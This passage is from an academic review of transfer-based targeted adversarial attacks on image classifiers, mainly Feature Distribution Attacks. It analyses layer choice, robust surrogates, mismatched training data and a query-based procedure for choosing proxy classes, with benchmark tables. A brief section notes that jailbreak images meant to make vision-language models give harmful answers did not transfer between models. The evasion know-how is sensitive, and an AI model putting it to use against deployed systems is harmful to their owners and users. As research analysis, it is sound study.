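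The black-box model's family matters about as much as the attack does. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, the full attack scores 77.1% on its larger relative DenseNet-201 and 24.4% on MobileNetV2. An average over black-box models therefore depends heavily on which ones the testers included, and no transformer appears in either FDA table. Error rates are also a poor substitute for targeted success, since under TMIM, MobileNetV2 makes more mistakes than any other black-box model in the table but returns the target class least often.

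Tests that name the same network may use different weights. Wang and colleagues recommend the latest pretrained weights in the PyTorch library, whereas the FDA tests used those available in 2020, so a replication today might not reproduce the old figures. The photographs can also differ between columns. The NeurIPS test draws a new set for each pair of networks, while *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses 500 samples that all of its surrogates and black-box systems classify correctly before the attack. This makes its columns directly comparable but excludes every image that any one system misclassifies.

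The ranking of two attacks at one budget may not hold at another. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* compares a fine-tuned version of the Logit attack with TTP, which trains a network to generate perturbations for one target class. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the two have about the same success rate at 16 steps, but at 8 steps the Logit version leads by 44.8% to 38.6%. Halving the budget lowered the Logit version's success rate by 34 points, from 78.8%. The FDA papers report no targeted results below 16 steps. *Shared Vulnerabilities* also tests targeted attacks at 4 steps, but treats that as an overly strict stress test, so 8 would be a sensible second budget for FDA.

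The number of rounds can also decide a comparison. Output-loss attacks in particular keep improving long after the tenth round. In one test in *Logit Margin Matters*, the Logit attack's success rate rises from 31.4% after 20 rounds to 71.8% after 300. *SoK* (2023), a review of pitfalls in testing black-box attacks, recommends running each attack until its success rate levels off. It also warns that more rounds sometimes hurt, and that a real attacker can't know when it is best to stop. A reviewer should therefore check that the testers fixed the number of rounds in advance and did not pick the best one after seeing the black-box model's outputs.

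Neither FDA table includes a defended model, and the ICLR abstract limits its claim to undefended ones. This was common in 2020, but larger and broader tests are now feasible. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) assembled 98 undefended and 92 defended models for its transfer study, and excluded each surrogate from the models it attacked. It did not test FDA, so it does not show how well FDA works against defended models.

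## Why these layers transfer best

In the layer sweeps, attacks on convolutional surrogates transferred best when they used a layer about three-quarters of the way through the network. The hypothesis behind FDA would explain this, since it holds that earlier layers do not yet represent a concept such as a fire truck, and later layers process that concept in ways specific to the surrogate.

In the ICLR paper, Inkawhich and colleagues go further and propose that the peak of the success curve "directly encodes" the point where one kind of processing gives way to the other.

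If that were right, a tester could find the best layer by examining the surrogate alone, without a sweep or a second network.

### Two earlier findings

The hypothesis builds on two studies of what networks learn at different depths. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues split the ImageNet classes at random into two sets of 500 and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on the other set of classes. They counted the copied features as general if the resulting network was as accurate as one trained entirely on that second set. Accuracy hardly dropped with one or two copied layers, dropped a little with three, and dropped more with four to seven.

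Some of the loss occurred even without a change of classes. As a control, Yosinski and colleagues froze the copied layers and retrained the upper ones on the original classes. Accuracy fell when they split the network in the middle, most of all at layers 4 and 5. They concluded that neighbouring layers adapt to each other during training in ways that retraining the upper layers alone cannot restore. This co-adaptation caused most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, while specialisation to the original classes caused most of it at layers 6 and 7.

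In that study, "specific" means specific to a task. Two ImageNet classifiers have the same task, so features specialised for ImageNet labels should suit both. The FDA hypothesis also requires late layers to differ between networks trained for the same task. The control experiment comes closer to testing this, but the dependence it found was strongest in the middle of the network and had nearly disappeared by layer 6.

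In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of one architecture on ImageNet from different random starting weights, then paired each unit in one network with the most strongly correlated unit in another. Of the five convolutional layers, the first matched best and the fourth worst, with a better match again at the fifth. This pattern doesn't fit the hypothesis well, because the hypothesis predicts that features stay similar until late in the network and then diverge.

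Matching single units is a strict test. Li and colleagues also found that groups of units in different networks span similar low-dimensional subspaces, even when the individual units don't match. For example, one network might represent faces with six units and another with five. An auxiliary classifier takes in the whole feature map, so FDA may work even if the networks share only the subspace.

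### Disruption in both networks

The ICLR paper uses the auxiliary classifiers to make four measurements that bear on the hypothesis. Disruption is the rise in a layer's estimated target-class probability:

$$\text{disruption}_l = p(y = y_{tgt} \mid f_l(x+\delta)) - p(y = y_{tgt} \mid f_l(x))$$

If a layer's fire truck classifier scores a goose image 0.02 before the attack and 0.82 after it, the disruption at that layer is 0.80. For the black-box model, the ICLR paper used the separate classifiers mentioned earlier, which a real attacker couldn't train.

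Attacks on the earliest layers disrupted early layers most, and the disruption faded in later ones. These attacks still caused many errors, so the perturbation evidently grew as it passed through the network, but not toward the target class. TMIM disrupted the surrogate's last layers, but not necessarily those of the black-box model. Attacks on the best layers heavily disrupted both networks at most depths.

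This is roughly what the hypothesis predicts, but some of it would hold under any explanation. The attack directly maximises the probability at the surrogate's attacked layer, so a high value there is expected. A high value at the black-box model's output is nearly the same measure as the targeted success rate. The black-box model's middle layers are more informative, because the attack has no access to them and does not optimise them.

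In the NeurIPS paper, Inkawhich and colleagues measured disruption over 5,000 images per attack, in both directions between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. Adding a second, shallower layer to the attack increased disruption in the early layers of both networks, and adding deeper layers increased it in the later layers of both. A change aimed at one depth of the surrogate therefore takes effect at a similar depth in a network with a different architecture. This is probably the best evidence in either paper that the two networks build up similar features in a similar order.

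### Divergence from the surrogate's output

The second measurement asks how closely the auxiliary classifiers at each layer agree with the surrogate's own prediction. Inkawhich and colleagues used 500 images from the ten classes in their pilot. For each image and layer, they applied a softmax to the ten classifiers' logits, which gives a probability distribution $a$ over the ten classes. They did the same with the surrogate's logits for those classes to get a distribution $b$, and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

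$$D_{KL}(a \,\|\, b) = \sum_c a_c \ln \frac{a_c}{b_c}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Suppose there were only three classes, and the classifiers gave (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) where the surrogate gave (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). The divergence would be

$$0.7 \ln \frac{0.7}{0.9} + 0.2 \ln \frac{0.2}{0.05} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.05} \approx -0.176 + 0.277 + 0.069 \approx 0.17 \text{ nats},$$

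where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The order matters, since swapping the two distributions gives 0.12.

In all three networks, agreement with the output was poor in the early layers and good in the late ones, and it began to rise sharply just after the best layer for attacks. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that beyond this point the classifiers follow the surrogate's output so closely that an attack on them starts to overfit to the surrogate's architecture.

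Agreement may rise in later layers only because the correct class becomes easier to read there, which would be true of any good network. The surrogate labels most ordinary photographs correctly, so any accurate classifier will agree with it on most of them. A tester can check this explanation by computing the same divergence against a different network's output. If ResNet-50's late layers come to agree with DenseNet-121's predictions as fast as with ResNet-50's own, the rise is not evidence of features peculiar to ResNet-50.

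The divergence also depends on how confident the classifiers are. Doubling the logits that produce (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) changes the probabilities to about (0.91, 0.07, 0.02). The classes stay in the same order, but the divergence from the surrogate's output falls from 0.17 to 0.02. A sharp bend in the curve could therefore mean that the classifiers at that depth became more confident while still favouring the same classes. Inkawhich and colleagues advise reading the shape of the curves and ignoring the values, but a change in confidence from layer to layer would alter the shape too.

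### Saliency and separability

A saliency map shows which parts of a photograph most affect a classifier's output. Inkawhich and colleagues used SmoothGrad to make these maps for the auxiliary classifiers. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the photograph. Each map shows which parts matter for the photograph's own class.

In DenseNet-121, the maps for layers at 14% and 34% of the depth covered large areas across the picture. At 66% and 72%, around the best layer, they had narrowed to the regions that also mattered at the output. This fits the idea that layers at that depth already represent what identifies the object. The maps don't help explain why still later layers are worse to attack, because the same regions matter there. The ICLR paper's evidence for that half of the hypothesis is the divergence curves. The maps are also only a qualitative check on a handful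 of images that the team picked as interesting.

Separability is meant to measure how far apart the classes lie at a given layer. The team ran FDA in tiny steps and counted how many it took for a classifier's score for a class to reach 99.9%. If an image of a goose needs 10 steps to reach that score for "goose" and 80 for "fire truck", the separability for that pair is 70 steps. The published figure for a layer is an average over many images and classes.

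VGG-19's classes were much less separable than those of the other two networks, and DenseNet-121's were generally the most separable. The three networks rank in the same order by how well they work as surrogates for transfer attacks. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that greater separation between classes gives the attack a less ambiguous target. That is plausible, but with only three networks, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six.

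All the layers showed some separability, including those close to the input. Early features therefore contain some information about the class, so the claim that class concepts form later can only be true as a matter of degree.

A more serious problem is that the measurement uses FDA to help explain why FDA works. The step count depends on how steeply the classifier's score rises and on where the classes lie. If one classifier's logits were twice another's, it would reach 99.9% at the point where the other reached 97%, so it would need fewer steps even though the features were the same. A measure that involves no attack, such as the distance between two classes' average feature maps divided by the spread within each class, would avoid this.

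### Is there a single turning point?

The four measurements cover only three networks, and Inkawhich and colleagues already knew the best layers when they interpreted the curves. Most curves bend somewhere, so it is easy to read too much into a bend near the best layer. A proper test would compute the curves for a new surrogate and use them to predict the best layer before running the sweep.

The results on layer choice also count against a single turning point in the surrogate. If such a point determined the best layer, every attack that tries to imitate the target class should work best near it. The statistic-alignment attacks covered earlier worked best at 97% of DenseNet-121's depth when given random targets, while FDA worked best at 72%. In the NeurIPS search, FDA's best layer in the same network moved to 62%, though perhaps partly by chance.

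The biggest problem for the hypothesis is that adding the output loss raised targeted success for every pair of ImageNet networks in the NeurIPS tests. If the last layers only added processing specific to the surrogate, using them should have made transfer worse or, at best, left it unchanged.

In that paper's test with ResNet-50 as the black-box model, adding the output loss left disruption about the same in the early and middle layers but raised it in the last three, where the target-class probability otherwise drops. Matching a fire truck's features in the middle of a network is therefore not enough, because the later layers can still lose the resemblance. Part of what the attack needs to get through those layers evidently transfers between networks.

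A side experiment in the same paper suggests that the late layers are specific to the set of labels more than to the individual network. The surrogate classified images into all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but the black-box models used only 15 broad ones. The output loss cut the five-layer attack's success from 45.5% to 36.3% on one model and to 37.5% on another. Inkawhich and colleagues think the decision boundaries differed too much for the surrogate's output to be relevant. This dependence on the labels is specialisation in the sense of Yosinski and colleagues, and it would also explain why the output loss helps when both networks have the same labels.

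It leaves open why TMIM, which uses only the output, transfers so badly between networks that do share their labels. A likely reason is that many perturbations can make the surrogate classify an image as a fire truck, and most of them exploit quirks of that network. Requiring the middle layers to also resemble those of a fire truck would rule out many of these, and the output loss could then select among the rest. If so, the value of attacking the middle or the end of the network depends on whether the two are combined, and the combination does best because a perturbation is less likely to satisfy both requirements by accident.

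### Slightly robust surrogates

Other work changes how the surrogate is trained rather than which layers the attack uses. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) used ResNet-50 surrogates that were adversarially trained, meaning they were trained on images perturbed to fool them so that they would learn to resist such changes. The robustness parameter is the total ($L_2$) size of the largest perturbation used in training, and 0 means ordinary training.

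They altered 1,000 images with the Logit attack, which raises the surrogate's output score for the target class. The attack ran for 300 rounds with a budget of 16/255, applying random transformations to the image and smoothing the gradient. To test whether features also carried over, they altered a photograph until the surrogate's penultimate layer gave nearly the same values as for a different photograph, the feature target. They then fed both pictures to the black-box model and measured the cosine similarity of its penultimate features, averaged over 9,900 pairs. A value of 1 means the features point in the same direction.

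| Black-box model | Targeted success: standard surrogate | Robustness 0.1 | Robustness 1 | Feature similarity: standard surrogate | Robustness 0.1 | Robustness 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| ResNet-50V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| MobileNetV2 | 22.9% | 52.5% | 47.2% | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
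| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Attacks on convolutional black-box models succeeded most often at a robustness of about 0.1. Slightly more robustness helped further against the vision transformer and CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. In each row, the robust surrogate that transferred better of the two also had the higher similarity before rounding. Similarities can't be compared between rows. For example, CLIP's similarity was 0.53, but almost no attacks on it succeeded.

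Springer and colleagues conclude that two standard networks may share few features, so an attack that transfers between them relies on a slight overlap or on a few very vulnerable features. The features of a slightly robust network overlap with those of every standard network they tried. They suspect that a very robust network does not use many of the fragile features that standard networks use, which would explain why transfer gets worse again.

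This gives the FDA hypothesis some support, because features near the end of a standard ResNet-50 carried over poorly to most other networks. But the test covered only the penultimate layer, so it can't show that networks have more in common in their middle layers. The success rates are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. With a robustness of 0.1, an attack on the output alone reached VGG-16's target class 78.8% of the time, so late layers aren't always a bad place to attack from. Whether they are seems to depend on how the network was trained.

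Transfer also depends on the attack. Even with the standard surrogate, the Logit attack reached the target on DenseNet-121 in 77.9% of cases, compared with 3.0% for TMIM between the same two architectures in the NeurIPS test. The conditions differ in several ways, including which photographs count, but the photographs are unlikely to explain such a large gap. More rounds, a better loss and random transformations presumably make the attack rely less on the surrogate's quirks. The ICLR team treated TMIM's poor transfer as evidence that output information is too specific to one network, but much of that failure may have come from TMIM itself.

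### Why perturbing features directly fails

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer et al., 2025) argues that perturbations of a model's input can transfer to other models, but perturbations of its internal representations transfer only if the models' representations are geometrically aligned. This seems at first to contradict the idea of attacking features.

Researchers trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. They then optimised a single perturbation to push 20 images of one class towards another, and added it either to the pixels or to the output of a hidden layer. Both kinds worked on the attacked network. On the other networks, the pixel perturbations did about as well or slightly worse, but the hidden-layer perturbations did far worse. Making the hidden-layer perturbations larger didn't help, and neither did optimising them on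 up to seven networks at once. The ones applied at the first layer transferred best, but even they transferred only occasionally.

To see why this difference arises, suppose a network computes features $\phi(x)$ and combines them into a score $w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second network has features $\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and weights $\tilde w = Q^T w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix such as a rotation. $Q$ cancels in the second network's score, so both networks give the same score to every image, and any change to the pixels changes both scores equally. But adding a vector $v$ directly to the features changes the first score by $w \cdot v$ and the second by $w \cdot Qv$.

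With two features, let $w = (1, 0)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, and let $Q$ be a quarter turn. The first network's score rises by 1, while the second's doesn't change. Gupta and colleagues show that for a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the effect on the second network is as likely to have the wrong sign as the right one. For the best attack of a given length, the average size of this effect is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of the effect on the first network, or 3.5% with 512 features.

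FDA is often called a feature-space attack, but it changes the pixels. The features only guide the choice of which pixels to change, and the attacker never inserts anything into the black-box model. Take the same idealised pair of networks, so that the black-box model's feature map is $\tilde f_l(x) = Q^{-1} f_l(x)$, and let $g$ be the surrogate's fire truck classifier. The matching classifier for the black-box model is $\tilde g(z) = g(Qz)$, and for any altered image

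$$\tilde g(\tilde f_l(x+\delta)) = g(Q\,Q^{-1} f_l(x+\delta)) = g(f_l(x+\delta)).$$

If the altered goose scores 99% at that layer of the surrogate, it also scores 99% at the same layer of the black-box model, even if their individual units differ. The black-box model computes its own version of the features from the altered pixels, so FDA needs the two networks to respond to the same patterns in the picture, but not to store the results in the same coordinates. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that networks share subspaces even though their individual units differ.

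Li and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both found the closest correspondence at the first layer, whereas FDA works best at much deeper layers. This suggests that something other than coordinate alignment makes a layer good for FDA.

This does not prove that FDA should transfer. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, and if two networks respond to different patterns, no matrix $Q$ will relate their features. Changing the input is not enough by itself, since TMIM does that too. An attack that changes pixels can also count as an attack on representations. Earlier studies found that images optimised to make one vision-language model give harmful answers did not seem to work on others. Gupta and colleagues explain this by treating the image as a perturbation of the language model's internal state, because each model has its own adapter for translating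 image features.

In their work on language models, attacks on internal representations transferred among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model, whose features had a cosine similarity above 0.9. The attacks mostly failed between independently developed models, which scored below 0.05, although some of those pairs scored as high as 0.99 on centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of overall structure that ignores rotations. Rotations don't affect FDA, however, so a measure that ignores them is the more sensible choice for predicting whether it will transfer. A tester should still compute that measure on perturbed images as well as clean ones, since two networks can respond similarly to ordinary photographs but differently to a perturbation.

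### An experiment that could decide

Attacks may transfer best from layers at about three-quarters depth because late layers are specific to each network. Standard networks may also rely on their own fragile features at every depth, or the auxiliary classifiers may happen to guide the attack best at three-quarters depth.

Adapting the control experiment of Yosinski and colleagues could test the claim about late layers. A researcher would copy a trained ResNet-50, freeze the copy's first $n$ blocks, and retrain the rest from new random weights on the same photographs. The copy would then differ from the original only after block $n$. The researcher would attack the original with TMIM, test the resulting images on the copy, and repeat for several values of $n$.

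If late processing prevents transfer, TMIM should still rarely reach the target on a copy that shares the first 12 of 16 blocks, while FDA at block 12 should do well. If fragile features that form earlier prevent it, TMIM should do well even when the two networks share only the first half. Splitting a network in the middle may make the copy less accurate, so the test should use only photographs that both networks classify correctly.

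A layer sweep on a slightly robust ResNet-50 would then test the role of training. If late layers are specific to each network however it was trained, an attack on a middle layer should still transfer much better than one on the output. If slight robustness removes most of the network-specific features, an attack on the output should transfer nearly as well as one on the best layer. Both attacks would need the same number of rounds and the same image transformations.

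Running each sweep with both the fully connected and the convolutional classifiers would show whether the peak comes from the network. If the peak moves when only the classifiers change, they are at least part of the cause. With 14 layers, ten classes, two surrogates and two classifier designs, this takes 560 classifiers, about half the number needed to cover all of ImageNet at one layer.

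## When the two models were trained on different images or classes

In the main ImageNet tests, the surrogate and the black-box model were trained on the same photographs and the same 1,000 labels. In the NeurIPS paper, Inkawhich and colleagues note that owners often withhold training data for commercial, security or privacy reasons, so they also ran three tests in which the two models shared less. The workshop paper added tests in which the models had no labels in common.

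### Why a shared training set flatters transfer

Two networks trained on the same images can learn the same accidental correlations. If most of the fire trucks in the training set stand in front of grey concrete, for example, both networks may treat grey concrete as a sign of a fire truck, and a perturbation that imitates it will then work on both. The same perturbation might not work on a network trained on other pictures of fire trucks. Shared labels also help the attack transfer, because the black-box model then has the target class and separates it from the same alternatives.

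In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) list 18 published attacks and find that nearly all were tested with overlapping training data and labels. To measure the effect of this overlap, they collected about two million pictures from services such as Flickr and Google and trained surrogates on up to 25 classes from this collection. They then trained generators to fool groups of these surrogates and recorded how much the perturbations lowered the accuracy of ordinary ImageNet models.

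With three surrogates, accuracy fell by 53.9 percentage points, compared with 57.8 when the surrogates were themselves ImageNet models. With two different groups of four surrogates, the drops were 57.1 points compared with 67.5, and 58.1 compared with 71.9. Sharing data and labels therefore added 4 to 14 points to the drop. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the photographs, because the ImageNet surrogates also had 1,000 classes. It counts errors of any kind, and targeted attacks could lose much more when data and labels aren't shared.

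### Same broad classes, no shared photographs

For the NeurIPS tests, Inkawhich and colleagues built small datasets by merging ImageNet classes into broad ones. Sets A and B have 15 classes each and share ten labels but no photographs. The birds in set A, for example, are bramblings, juncos, bulbuls, jays and magpies, while those in set B are house finches, indigo buntings, robins, chickadees and water ouzels. A third set, C, has 20 broad classes.

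The surrogate was always a ResNet-50 and the black-box model a DenseNet-121. These are the targeted success rates in percent, and all FDA versions include the feature-distance term:

| Surrogate's data | Black-box model's data | TMIM | One layer | Five layers | Five layers + output loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | Set A | 19.2 | 57.3 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| Set A | Set B | 11.7 | 45.8 | 61.9 | 63.1 |
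| Set B | Set B | 21.4 | 60.8 | 75.4 | 78.5 |
| Set B | Set A | 11.4 | 40.8 | 54.0 | 56.2 |
| All of ImageNet | Set B | 3.3 | 21.0 | 45.5 | 36.3 |
| All of ImageNet | Set A | 2.7 | 18.9 | 45.5 | 37.5 |
| Set A | All of ImageNet | 0.9 | 6.9 | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| Set B | All of ImageNet | 1.0 | 8.1 | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Set C | All of ImageNet | 2.7 | 14.1 | 22.4 | 23.9 |

The first two rows show the effect of losing access to the black-box model's training photographs. Both rows use the same surrogate, and the attacked pictures come from its validation set. When the black-box model was trained on set B instead of set A, the full attack's success rate fell from 77.8% to 63.1%, a loss of about a fifth, while TMIM's fell from 19.2% to 11.7%, a loss of about two fifths. In the other direction, the full attack lost 28% of its success and TMIM lost 47%. FDA therefore depends on shared photographs, but less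 than an attack on the output does.

TMIM's error rate rose instead, from 29.9% to 37.8% between the first two rows, probably because the attacked pictures show kinds of bird, dog and boat that the second black-box model has never seen. Even without an attack, that model gets only 88% of the pictures from set A's shared classes right, compared with 95.5% of its own. The test excludes the pictures it gets wrong, but it may get many of the rest right by such a small margin that almost any disturbance would cause an error. An untargeted test could therefore make the attack appear to transfer better to unfamiliar data.

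The 63.1% is not directly comparable to the 57.9% that the same attack scored between full ImageNet models, because with 15 labels a wrong label picked at random matches the target once in 14 times instead of once in 999. Sets A and B are also halves of one collection, so they share a style of photograph and a labelling process. A company's own pictures would probably differ more.

### A thousand labels against fifteen

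When one network has narrow labels and the other broad ones, the testers have to decide what counts as a hit.

With the full ImageNet surrogate, an attacker who wants the set B model to return "bird" randomly picks one of the five kinds of bird in that class, such as house finch, and targets it. The attack succeeds if the black-box model returns "bird". In the opposite case, the surrogate has only the broad label, so the attacker targets "bird" and succeeds if the 1,000-class model returns any of the five kinds in the surrogate's class.

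The second rule is strict because it accepts only five of ImageNet's more than one hundred dog breeds. Set A's dogs include the basset hound but not the beagle, so an attack aimed at "dog" counts as a failure if DenseNet-121 returns "beagle". An attacker who only needed the picture to pass as any breed of dog would succeed more often than the table suggests.

The full ImageNet surrogate had an advantage because its training images included all those used to train the 15-class models. Even so, TMIM reached the target only about 3% of the time. Matching five layers worked far better. Adding the output loss made the results worse at every number of layers from one to five.

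The way the attacker chooses the target suggests how mismatched decision boundaries could cause this. To make the surrogate certain of "house finch", the output loss has to push down the scores of its closest rivals, which are likely to be other small birds. The 15-class model makes no such distinction, so this part of the perturbation is wasted and may even remove some of what makes the picture look like a bird. A tester could check this by adding up the surrogate's probabilities for all five kinds of bird and maximising the total. If the explanation is right, the output loss should then stop hurting. (The auxiliary classifiers also aim at one kind of bird, but their features in the middle layers may be less specific to it.)

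With a 15-class surrogate against the full ImageNet model, the best hit rates were only 12.6% and 12.2%. These are still far above chance. The attack from set A caused errors on 59.3% of the pictures, and if those errors had been spread evenly over the 999 wrong labels, about 0.3% would have counted as hits. Inkawhich and colleagues think the surrogate learned less detailed features because its task was simpler. They reused the layers found for 15-class surrogates without a new search.

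The surrogate trained on set C did about twice as well, at 23.9%, or 24.3% with four layers. They conclude that the size of the surrogate's dataset matters greatly. Set C covers 100 of the original ImageNet classes, against 73 for each of the smaller sets, so size is a plausible cause. But the sets also group different animals and objects, which changes how hard each target is, and three surrogates are too few to separate the two effects.

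### Choosing a proxy class

If the surrogate has no label for the target class, the attacker can't train auxiliary classifiers for it. In the workshop paper, Inkawhich and colleagues attack towards a proxy instead, which is a class the surrogate does have and which the black-box model tends to mistake for the target:

1. Take ordinary, unaltered photographs of each of the surrogate's classes and send them to the black-box model.
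2. Record the label it returns for each one.
3. Build a table with a row for each surrogate class $i$ and a column for each black-box label $j$, and fill in the share of class $i$'s photographs that received label $j$.
4. Look down the column for the target class and choose a surrogate class with a high share as the proxy.
5. Run FDA as before, using the proxy's auxiliary classifiers in place of the target's.

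In symbols, the entry in the table is

$$C_{ij} = \frac{\text{number of photographs of class } i \text{ that the black-box model labels } j}{\text{number of photographs of class } i}.$$

Suppose the attacker sends 250 pictures of cars to a model that has a label for large vehicles but none for cars. The model still has to return one of its labels. If it returns "large vehicle" for 200 of them, the entry is 0.8, and cars are a promising proxy.

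The method therefore needs queries, but it uses only the labels they return, and the attacker builds the table once for all later attacks. Inkawhich and colleagues call the number of queries small. In their largest test, they sent all 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set. A rate limit could slow this down, but the pictures are all ordinary photographs, so a filter for adversarial images would have nothing to detect.

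An attacker may also be able to guess the pairs, since most of the strong ones were intuitive, such as lizards for snakes. The pattern was much the same for three black-box architectures, so it seems to depend mainly on the two datasets. The attacker could therefore keep the same table if the owner switched to another architecture.

### A car passes for a truck, a boat does not

Inkawhich and colleagues first tested this with 30 broad classes, each made up of five ImageNet classes. They divided the broad classes between the surrogates and the black-box models in two ways. In the easier division, both groups of models have some dogs, cats and vehicles, but of different kinds. In the harder one, the surrogates have all the dogs, while the black-box models have all the cats and road vehicles.

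They ran FDA on four layers each of a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 at the same time, without the output loss. They tested the results on six black-box architectures, with about 3,300 pictures per architecture for each pair of target and proxy. All the pictures came from the black-box model's own classes, and it classified them correctly before the attack. The table gives averages over the six for a selection of pairs:

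| Division | Target | Proxy | TMIM, targeted success | FDA, error rate | FDA, targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6.2% | 75.8% | 65.3% |
| Easier | Snake | Lizard | 12.3% | 69.8% | 56.5% |
| Easier | Beetle | Insect | 8.1% | 68.0% | 32.0% |
| Easier | Beetle | Spider | 2.5% | 45.9% | 5.7% |
| Easier | Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1% | 59.9% | 2.1% |
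| Harder | Large vehicle | Train | 8.1% | 60.8% | 44.8% |
| Harder | Spider | Insect | 7.0% | 55.7% | 44.4% |
| Harder | House cat | Spaniel | 5.1% | 59.7% | 22.5% |
| Harder | Large vehicle | Boat | 3.0% | 48.0% | 6.3% |
| Harder | Fungus | Fruit | 2.2% | 51.7% | 5.6% |

The surrogates' "small vehicle" class consists of station wagons, convertibles, jeeps, pickups and sports cars. The black-box models have no such class. Their only vehicles are ambulances, school buses, snowploughs, tow trucks and trailer trucks, grouped as "large vehicle". That class is the natural alternative when the attacker alters a picture of a monkey to look like a small vehicle in the surrogates' middle layers. The black-box models classified the altered pictures as "large vehicle" in 65.3% of cases on average, from 48.8% on ResNet-152 to 83.4% on DenseNet-169.

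Boats were also among the strongest proxies for large vehicles in the table of labels, but attacking towards boats got pictures labelled as large vehicles only 2.1% of the time, though it caused errors on 59.9% of them. If those errors had been spread evenly over the 14 wrong labels, 4.3% of the pictures would have been labelled as large vehicles, so the attack did worse than chance.

Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that a strong correspondence is not enough for an attack to succeed. They don't explain why boats fail, but a difference between the two measurements may help explain it. The table records how the model labels whole photographs of boats when it has no label for a boat, so "large vehicle" may win only because snakes, monkeys and clothing fit even less well. The attack adds a faint pattern to a picture that still shows a monkey, and a weak preference for trucks may not be enough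 to change the model's label.

The auxiliary classifier may also pick the wrong features. It learns what separates boats from the surrogate's other classes, including small vehicles. If the features that boats share with trucks, such as windows and painted metal sides, are mostly ones that cars also have, they do little to identify a boat. The classifier would then give more weight to hulls and water, which don't suggest a truck. A tester can check this by retraining the boat classifier without small vehicles as negatives. If the targeted success rate rises, the choice of negatives was at least part of the problem.

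They also suggest that reliable success requires a strong correspondence. That is reasonable, but they tested only the strongest pairs, so the results can't confirm it.

The attack's success also depends on the class of the original picture. With snakes as the target and lizards as the proxy, it succeeded on 84% of monkeys but only 32% of clothing. With beetles as the target and insects as the proxy, success ranged from 51% for terriers to 16% for fungi. No starting class was best for both targets, so an attacker who can choose the picture would need to try several.

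The limited choice of target is a bigger restriction. The eleven pairs tested in the easier division cover nine of the black-box model's 15 labels, and only five of those nine had a success rate above 50%. Two of the five are the dog labels, and the test counted either as a success. The ten pairs in the harder division cover seven labels, none of which reached 50%. The method therefore suits an attacker who can accept any of several labels better than one who needs a specific label.

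Further queries can make up for much of this, as they did between ImageNet models. With monkeys as the proxy for weasels and their relatives, success rose from 24% with FDA alone to 61% after 500 queries and 81% after 1,000. After 1,000 queries, success was 55% when starting from TMIM and 30% when starting from the clean picture.

### From objects to scenes

In the largest test, Inkawhich and colleagues attacked models trained on Places365, a dataset of photographs labeled with 365 kinds of scene. The surrogates were three ImageNet models, trained mostly to classify objects. The researchers chose twenty promising pairs of classes, one from each dataset, and tested each pair on three black-box models. In eight pairs, both datasets have the target class, sometimes under slightly different names. The other twelve pair the target scene with a related object, such as a campsite with a tent.

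| Target scene | ImageNet class | In both datasets? | TMIM, targeted success | FDA, targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe shop | Shoe shop | yes | 3.5% | 80.8% |
| Fountain | Fountain | yes | 8.9% | 71.4% |
| Butcher shop | Butcher shop | yes | 1.5% | 21.3% |
| Barn | Barn | yes | 2.0% | 20.9% |
| Campsite | Mountain tent | no | 2.0% | 59.5% |
| Bedchamber | Four-poster bed | no | 10.2% | 55.3% |
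| Church | Altar | no | 0.6% | 14.1% |
| Playground | Swing | no | 1.8% | 12.9% |
| Lighthouse | Beacon | no | 0.5% | 12.7% |
| Hot spring | Geyser | no | 0.1% | 6.6% |

FDA averages 44% on the eight shared classes and 26% on the other twelve. Sharing a class clearly helps, but it doesn't guarantee a better result. Attacks targeting "four-poster bed" produced "bedchamber" far more often than attacks targeting "barn" produced "barn". Even the weakest pair is well above chance. At the error rate for hot springs, choosing randomly among the 364 wrong labels would produce the intended one in about 0.2% of attacks.

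FDA caused errors on at least 75% of the pictures for every pair. When targeted success is low, the attack therefore usually produces some other wrong scene, but the published results don't show which. A tester should keep the full list of returned labels. If most failed attacks on "hot spring" are labeled as one or two similar scenes, a different proxy might fix the problem. Errors scattered over many labels would suggest that the geyser features did not transfer at all.

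These twenty pairs are the promising ones out of 365 possible targets, so their average says little about a target chosen at random.

### When the "unknown" data leaks into training

In *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025) question whether cross-dataset attacks really work without knowledge of the black-box model's data. They found that several targeted attacks train a perturbation generator on one dataset but compute its loss with a surrogate trained on the dataset the attacker is supposed to know nothing about, which gives the generator information about the target classes. *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023), which presents one of these attacks, had explicitly described its attacker as having no access to the target domain's data.

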